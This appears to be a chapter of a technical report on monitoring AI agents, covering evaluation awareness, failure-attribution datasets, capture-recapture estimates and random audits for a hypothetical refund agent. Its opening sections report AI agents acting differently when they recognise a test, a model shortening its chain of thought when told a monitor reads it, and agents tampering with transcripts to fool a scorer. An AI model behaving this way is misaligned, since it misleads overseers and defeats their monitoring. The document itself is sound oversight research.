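Suppose an agent issues out-of-bounds refunds in 2 per cent of cases when it does not recognise a test (r) and in none when it does (s). If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the observed rate is 0.4 per cent. A thousand staged cases would then produce about four out-of-bounds refunds, while a thousand equally tempting real cases would produce 20. Tests can also overstate the real rate, because an agent that regards a test as harmless may take risks it would avoid with real customers, making s larger than r.

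Awareness of monitoring can also distort the signals, even if the agent makes the same decision. Gizmodo quotes Astra's system card as reporting that, in one evaluation, telling the model that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it shorten that text disproportionately. The evaluation isolates the effect of telling the model, but it does not show how often Astra would suspect a monitor without being told. If a staged case makes an agent suspect one, a monitor of reasoning text will have less to read than in ordinary use, and its measured detection rate may be too low, unless the agent also assumes that its real work is monitored, in which case the text may be just as short there.

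The July incident shows a related distortion outside a controlled experiment. The agents knew their work would be scored, so they tampered with the transcripts they expected the scorer to read. An agent serving customers would have no scorer to deceive, so it might leave a more accurate transcript. However, OpenAI reports little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers. The agents described their deceptions quite openly in their reasoning, which they left intact and which revealed more than the transcripts they altered.

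A model can also behave differently in a test for reasons other than recognising that it is being tested. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing the lighter test setup with the production software and system prompt lowered this rate, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The comparison changed both the instructions and the surrounding program, so it does not measure whether the model recognised a test. It shows that an operator should run her test cases with the same prompt, tools and restrictions that her customers' agent has.

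One way to address the problem is to build tests from real traffic. An operator can take yesterday's refund requests, restore the order database to its earlier state, and have the agent handle them again. The customers' spelling mistakes, half-finished sentences and irrelevant complaints are then real, which removes many of the clues that an invented case would contain. OpenAI used this approach when it replayed tasks in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and its simulation on internal coding tasks appears to do the same on a much larger scale.

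Replay should reduce evaluation awareness, but we don't know by how much, because neither of OpenAI's accounts reports how often the model took a replayed task for a test. OpenAI notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and engineers cannot reconstruct the environment perfectly. The refund shop's stand-in for the payment service could also reveal to the model that it is being tested, for example by always answering instantly or rejecting a valid card.

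The operator can check whether the setting affects the agent's behaviour by presenting the request for the brother's refund alone in one set of runs and among ordinary replayed conversations in another. A clear difference in the rate of out-of-bounds refunds, or in the length of the agent's reasoning, would show that it does. Equal rates would be less informative, because the agent might have recognised both sets as tests, or neither.

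## Choosing signals from natural failures and random audits

Failures from ordinary work avoid the problem of evaluation awareness because the agent is not being tested. They also include mistakes that operators would not think to inject. Operators can learn from them by studying past incidents, replaying stored failures with some fields removed, having people label ordinary runs, or auditing a random sample. The main weakness of most of this evidence is that it starts with failures somebody has already noticed.

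### Incidents and replays

The operator can make a grid with a row for each past incident and a column for each signal she records or could record. She marks a cell if the signal looked abnormal before anyone noticed the harm. An empty column means that signal has not helped so far, and an empty row means she needs a signal that isn't in the grid. In the refund shop, she would mark status and duration for a payment outage, but only the comparison of accounts for the refund to the customer's brother.

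The grid is useful if future failures resemble past ones. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within a fixed group of agents are often of a limited number of kinds and tend to recur. A new model or tool could introduce new kinds of failure, so the grid becomes less reliable after every such change.

Incident lists also favour failures that are easy to notice. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 production incidents, which covers token overruns, runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. Most of these would show up on a bill. An operator who relied on this catalogue would have reason to monitor spending and repetition, but not to check whether the agent refunded the right customer's order.

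In a replay, the operator takes stored traces of known failures and healthy runs, hides one group of fields, and reruns the monitor on them. If hiding the prompts changes neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate, she has some reason to stop storing them. The earlier experiments on decision content and agents' inputs worked the same way. The agent does not run again, so no money moves. But a replay can test only recorded fields, so an operator who never captured tool arguments cannot learn from old traces whether they would have helped. She would do better to capture everything for a few weeks and then decide what to drop.

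A reader often needs much less than the whole trace. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selected steps by following handoffs between agents and recurring values, and replaced repeated text with references. In four tests, a model given this shorter record found the decisive step 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points more often than with the best competing method, using 66 to 90 per cent fewer tokens. Like the compact traces in AgentChaosBench, this supports reading less of the trace, but it does not support storing less of it.

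The same comparison can test an additional signal. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to find the step at which a failed run became unrecoverable. They then also gave it a list of constraints the run had broken. A model had derived the constraints from tool descriptions, any written policy and the run itself. In one run, an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, and a constraint checked that number by counting the options in the tool's response.

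In simulated retail tasks, the list raised the share of correctly located steps from 29.9 to 42.7 per cent. For Flash, an agent that diagnoses incidents in production cloud services, it made little difference (80.2 versus 81.7 per cent), perhaps because those runs had a median of only three steps. The list can also be misleading. When a query failed because of a faulty endpoint, most of the constraint checks were about how the agent had written the query. A cheaper version of the method, which generates all the constraints at once, cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

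### What the main collections contain

Most operators have too few recorded failures of their own for such tests, but they can use published collections. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides MAST, a list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail, and a large set of labelled runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides Who&When, a set of failed runs labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) provides OpenTelemetry traces with individual errors marked. AgentRx also includes a collection, and in March 2026 Shah and colleagues sorted faults from open-source projects into 34 types.

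| Collection | Contents | Who labelled it | Where the cases came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks | experts for a small part, a model for most | coding, mathematics and general benchmarks |
| Who&When | 184 failed runs from 127 systems | three experts, about 84 hours | questions with known answers |
| TRAIL | 148 runs with 841 errors | four annotators | web research and software repair |
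| AgentRx | 170 failed runs | three annotators, 62.5 hours | benchmarks, plus 42 runs of Flash |
| Shah and colleagues | 385 faults | two researchers | problems that developers reported or fixed |

The quality of the labels varies. For MAST, six experts derived the categories from 150 runs. Three people then labelled 15 runs in batches of five, discussing disagreements and revising the definitions after each batch, until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 labelled the rest. When Cemri and colleagues compared o1 with the human experts, o1 found 77 per cent of the failure modes they marked, and about 17 per cent of its labels were wrong. MAST's figures, such as 15.7 per cent for repeated steps, therefore partly reflect which failures o1 tends to detect.

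In Who&When, expert annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each run and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Who&When also leaves out many runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose group of agents, because the logs were too long to annotate easily. This probably removed some of the failures that are hardest to diagnose.

Collections also differ in how they define the step responsible for a failure. Who&When labels the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, while AgentRx labels the first failure from which the agents did not recover. For one run in both collections, Barke and colleagues rejected the original label because the agents had worked around the labeled problem by switching tools, and the failure became unrecoverable only later, because of an invented file path.

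The collections aren't independent either. Of the 170 AgentRx runs, 89 came from Who&When or MAST. Not all of TRAIL's failures are natural, because Deshpande and colleagues added output limits and other instructions to the software-repair agent's prompt to bring out errors.

### Failures that somebody noticed

An operator could draw opposite conclusions about what to record from two of these collections. Of the 352 symptoms Shah and colleagues list, only 24 (6.8 per cent) are anomalies in an agent's behaviour. The most common symptoms are invalid data, execution errors and unhandled exceptions, which suggests recording statuses and error messages. In AgentRx, by contrast, only about 8 of the 170 critical failures (5 per cent) were system failures such as an unreachable service. About 52 (31 per cent) occurred because an agent misread a tool's output, which suggests recording and checking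 content.

The difference comes largely from how the cases were found. Shah and colleagues' sample includes only faults that developers reported or fixed, and it leaves out reports that nobody could reproduce. If the refund agent overlooks a discount once in a hundred refunds, a customer's complaint about it could easily be left out for that reason.

Benchmarks have the opposite bias. They probably contain too few operational faults, because their tools run in a test environment and seldom break. In Flash, the only production system in AgentRx, system failures made up 14.3 per cent of critical failures, compared with 0 to 2.6 per cent in the rest of AgentRx. Benchmarks expose silent wrong answers because someone wrote down the right answer in advance, but they miss errors the answer key doesn't cover, such as a refund of the right amount to the wrong person.

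Bai and colleagues make a similar criticism of MAST, which they say leaves out failures with no outward sign such as a crash, an error or an unfinished task. Barke and colleagues also warn that categories learned from benchmarks can miss whatever the benchmarks miss.

Another problem with collecting only failed runs is that a sign common in failures may also be common in successes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to both kinds of run. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. An alarm for incorrect verification would be a reasonable choice for Gemini 3 Flash, but would flag half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs. An operator who had only the failed runs would probably choose it for GPT-OSS-120B, because 94 per cent is the higher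 figure.

Zhao and colleagues used natural successes and failures to compare signals. In 660 customer-service runs, a classifier given only the size of a run and the number of events had an AUROC of 0.619. Adding information about how steps depended on earlier ones raised this to 0.665. The same information helped more with software repairs, but that gain disappeared under one of the three statistical models. A company whose agents handle refunds probably can't rely on these measures to find failed runs.

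### Attribution accuracy in 2025 and 2026

If language models could reliably find the step that caused a failure, an operator could label many more failures and see which signals would have revealed each one. Their accuracy has risen considerably since the first tests in 2025. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on Who&When, both as a judge that read the whole run at once and with a graph of how steps influenced one another.

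| Result on Who&When | Best in the original 2025 study | Opus 5, whole run | Opus 5, influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent, all runs | 53.5% | about 62% | about 69% |
| Right step, all runs | 14.2% | about 39% | about 47% |
| Right step, Magentic-One runs only | 8.8% | 22.4% | 29.3% |

The approximate figures are averages across the two parts of the collection, weighted by number of runs. The comparison is not exact, because the original study averaged results from tests with and without the correct answer to the task, while Opus 5 was not given the answer. Who&When may also have been in newer models' training data, because its labels have been public since 2025.

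Accuracy depends on the method as well as the model. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* also lists A2P, a guided-reasoning method from 2025. Using the older GPT-4o, A2P found the right step in 47.5 per cent of Who&When's 126 shorter runs and 29.3 per cent of the Magentic-One runs. The plain Opus 5 judge did slightly worse on the shorter runs (46.4 per cent), and the influence graph equalled A2P on the Magentic-One runs. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, reading whole runs, identified the right step in 45.2 per cent of the shorter ones, where guessing would succeed in 11.9 per cent. Both A2P and the influence graph fail to find the right step in about seven in ten of the Magentic-One runs, which average 51.6 steps.

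Examining how agents use information can help further. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checked selected handoffs to see whether the receiving agent had introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it. Over 1,228 natural and injected failures, this raised step accuracy by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points, depending on the set, compared with having the same model read the whole run once. Tracing dependencies between steps gave mixed results by itself. The improvement came mainly from checking whether each agent had used its information correctly, which again requires access to content.

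The largest reported improvement is on TRAIL, where the task is to identify the location and type of each error. The best judge in the original 2025 tests scored 11 per cent. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 61.6 per cent on web research and 63.8 per cent on software repair when it examined the spans separately. The same model scored 14.6 and 1.4 per cent when it read whole traces.

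These scores are the share of reported errors that match a human label, so missed errors don't lower them, and they are closer to precision than to a detection rate. The researchers also work for Deepchecks, a company with an interest in agent evaluation. Still, the gap between the two ways of using GPT-5.4 is so large that an operator with long traces should try checking them span by span.

### Estimating what the monitors missed

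Even if a model explains the known failures well, the operator still needs to know how many failures remain undetected. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 refunds in a month while two monitors watch it, and a person checks every alarm. One monitor detects 40 real failures and the other detects 30. Both detect 20 of the same failures, so together they detect 40 + 30 − 20 = 50.

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, gives an estimate of the total. The first monitor found 20 of the second monitor's 30 failures, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all failures, then its 40 are two-thirds of the total, N:

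N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

By this estimate, the monitors missed 10 failures. Allowing for chance, the total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The calculation assumes that the failures the second monitor detected are no easier for the first monitor to detect than any others. Suppose both monitors read only statuses and durations, and the agent also paid 100 wrong amounts that neither monitor could detect. The counts of 40, 30 and 20 stay the same, and so does the estimate of 60, but the true total is 160.

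More generally, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that the two monitors find failure i, with averages ā and b̄. If chance affects the monitors separately on each failure, the expected overlap is N(āb̄ + cov(a, b)), where cov(a, b) is the covariance, which is positive if the monitors tend to find the same failures. The estimate is then roughly

N × āb̄ / (āb̄ + cov(a, b)).

In the example with 160 failures, ā is 0.25 and b̄ is 0.1875, and the covariance of about 0.078 lowers the estimate to 60. Shared blind spots cause the same problem when a shop checks a model's answers by running the same model again.

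The estimate will instead be too high if the monitors have few failures in common, for example because one mainly catches timeouts and the other mainly catches wrong amounts. The operator can therefore treat the estimate as a minimum only if she has reason to think the monitors find similar failures.

### What a random audit adds

A random sample avoids this assumption because chance decides which runs a person reads. Suppose the two monitors flagged 150 refunds, 50 of them rightly, leaving 9,850 unflagged. A reviewer draws 500 of these at random and compares each with the order database, the customer's account and the ledger. At five minutes each, this takes about 42 hours. She finds four wrong refunds, which suggests that the monitors missed

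4/500 × 9,850 ≈ 79.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 20 to 200. But the audit is enough to reject the capture-recapture estimate. If the monitors had missed only 10 failures, an audit of this size would find at least four of them less than once in 500 attempts.

The audit also shows what kinds of failure the monitors miss. If all four refunds went to the wrong account, the operator knows which check to add next. She can also use the healthy refunds as a labelled baseline for measuring false alarms.

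The reviewer can also miss errors. If she reads only the trace, she won't see that an employee had already refunded the kettle by telephone, so she needs the ledger too. A second reviewer should independently judge some of the same runs, since even the Who&When experts were often unsure.

The main weakness of an audit is that it can miss rare failures. If one refund in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a sample of 500 has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. If the reviewer finds no failures in that sample, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, by the rule of three. The operator can sample expensive refunds more heavily, for example by reading one in ten refunds above €200 and one in a hundred of the rest. To estimate the total number of failures, she counts each failure among the expensive refunds as 10 and each failure among the rest as 100.

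She must also choose the sample before the software discards the traces of unflagged runs.

### The refund agent's choice

The following invented example shows how much the choice of test faults can matter. The refund shop can afford signals with a total cost of 2. For simplicity, each signal reveals every failure of the kinds listed for it and causes no false alarms. Full content could also reveal wrong amounts, but nobody here has written rules to find them. Ledger reconciliation compares each payment with the order's price and owner, and with the account of the customer who requested the refund. The injection test contains ten timeouts, ten loops and ten misrouted calls.

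| Signal | Cost | What it reveals | Injected faults found, of 30 | Natural failures found, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call status | 1 | timeouts | 10 | 20 |
| Repeat counts | 1 | loops | 10 | 10 |
| Full content | 4 | misrouted calls | 10 | 5 |
| Ledger reconciliation | 2 | wrong amounts, unauthorised refunds | 0 | 65 |

The ledger finds none of the injected faults, so the operator drops it. Full content is too expensive, so she chooses call status and repeat counts, which find 20 of the 30 faults. The test's measurements are correct, but the injected faults include none of those that the ledger reveals.

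The 100 natural failures consist of 20 timeouts, 10 loops, 5 misrouted calls, 25 wrong amounts and 40 unauthorised refunds. Call status and repeat counts find 30 of them. With the same budget, the ledger would find 65. A budget of 3 would cover the ledger and call status, which together would find 85. A budget of 4 would also cover repeat counts, raising the total to 95. Using that budget of 4 for full content instead would find 5.

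The operator does not need to know the exact mix of failures to make the better choice. If a random audit found only five of these failures, there would be a more than 75% chance that the kinds the ledger reveals would outnumber timeouts and loops.

Counting failures treats them as equally important, but they may not be. The ledger is no longer the better signal if catching a timeout or loop is worth more than about 2.2 times (65/30) as much as catching a wrong or unauthorised refund. That might be so if timeouts leave customers without their money and most wrong amounts involve only a few euros. Timing also matters, because a status alarm can go off while the customer is still waiting, whereas a nightly reconciliation finds a wrong refund only after the shop has paid it.

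### Signals and the evidence for them

The costs in the table are rough judgements for a shop like this one. "Neither" means that the case for a signal depends on reasoning rather than a measured detection rate.

| Signal | What it reveals | What it misses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call status and error type | tools that fail openly | wrong results with a success code | low | injected faults |
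| Duration and output size | long delays, oversized results | changes within the normal range | low | injected faults |
| Repeat counts | loops and stuck agents | agents that accept bad data at once | low | injected faults |
| Order of tool calls and links between steps | some failing runs | the right calls with a wrong argument | low | natural failures, with weak results for customer service |
| Tool arguments and results, with fixed checks | wrong totals, missing calls | wrong data from the tool, rules nobody wrote | medium, plus upkeep of the rules | natural failures, mostly of small models |
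| Decision content and agents' inputs | the step where a wrong choice began | causes outside the trace | medium to high, plus privacy risk | both |
| Full content, read by a model judge | changes of goal, some wrong choices | facts missing from the trace, errors the judge shares | high | both |
| Reasoning text | whether an agent knew an action was forbidden | intentions the agent does not write down | high | natural failures, from a few incidents |
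| Network and credential logs | contact with forbidden systems | misuse of permitted tools | medium | natural failures, from a few incidents |
| Ledger reconciliation | wrong and unauthorised payments | harm that involves no payment | medium, with a delay | neither |
| Random audit | unforeseen kinds of failure, and how many the monitors miss | very rare failures | high in staff time | neither |
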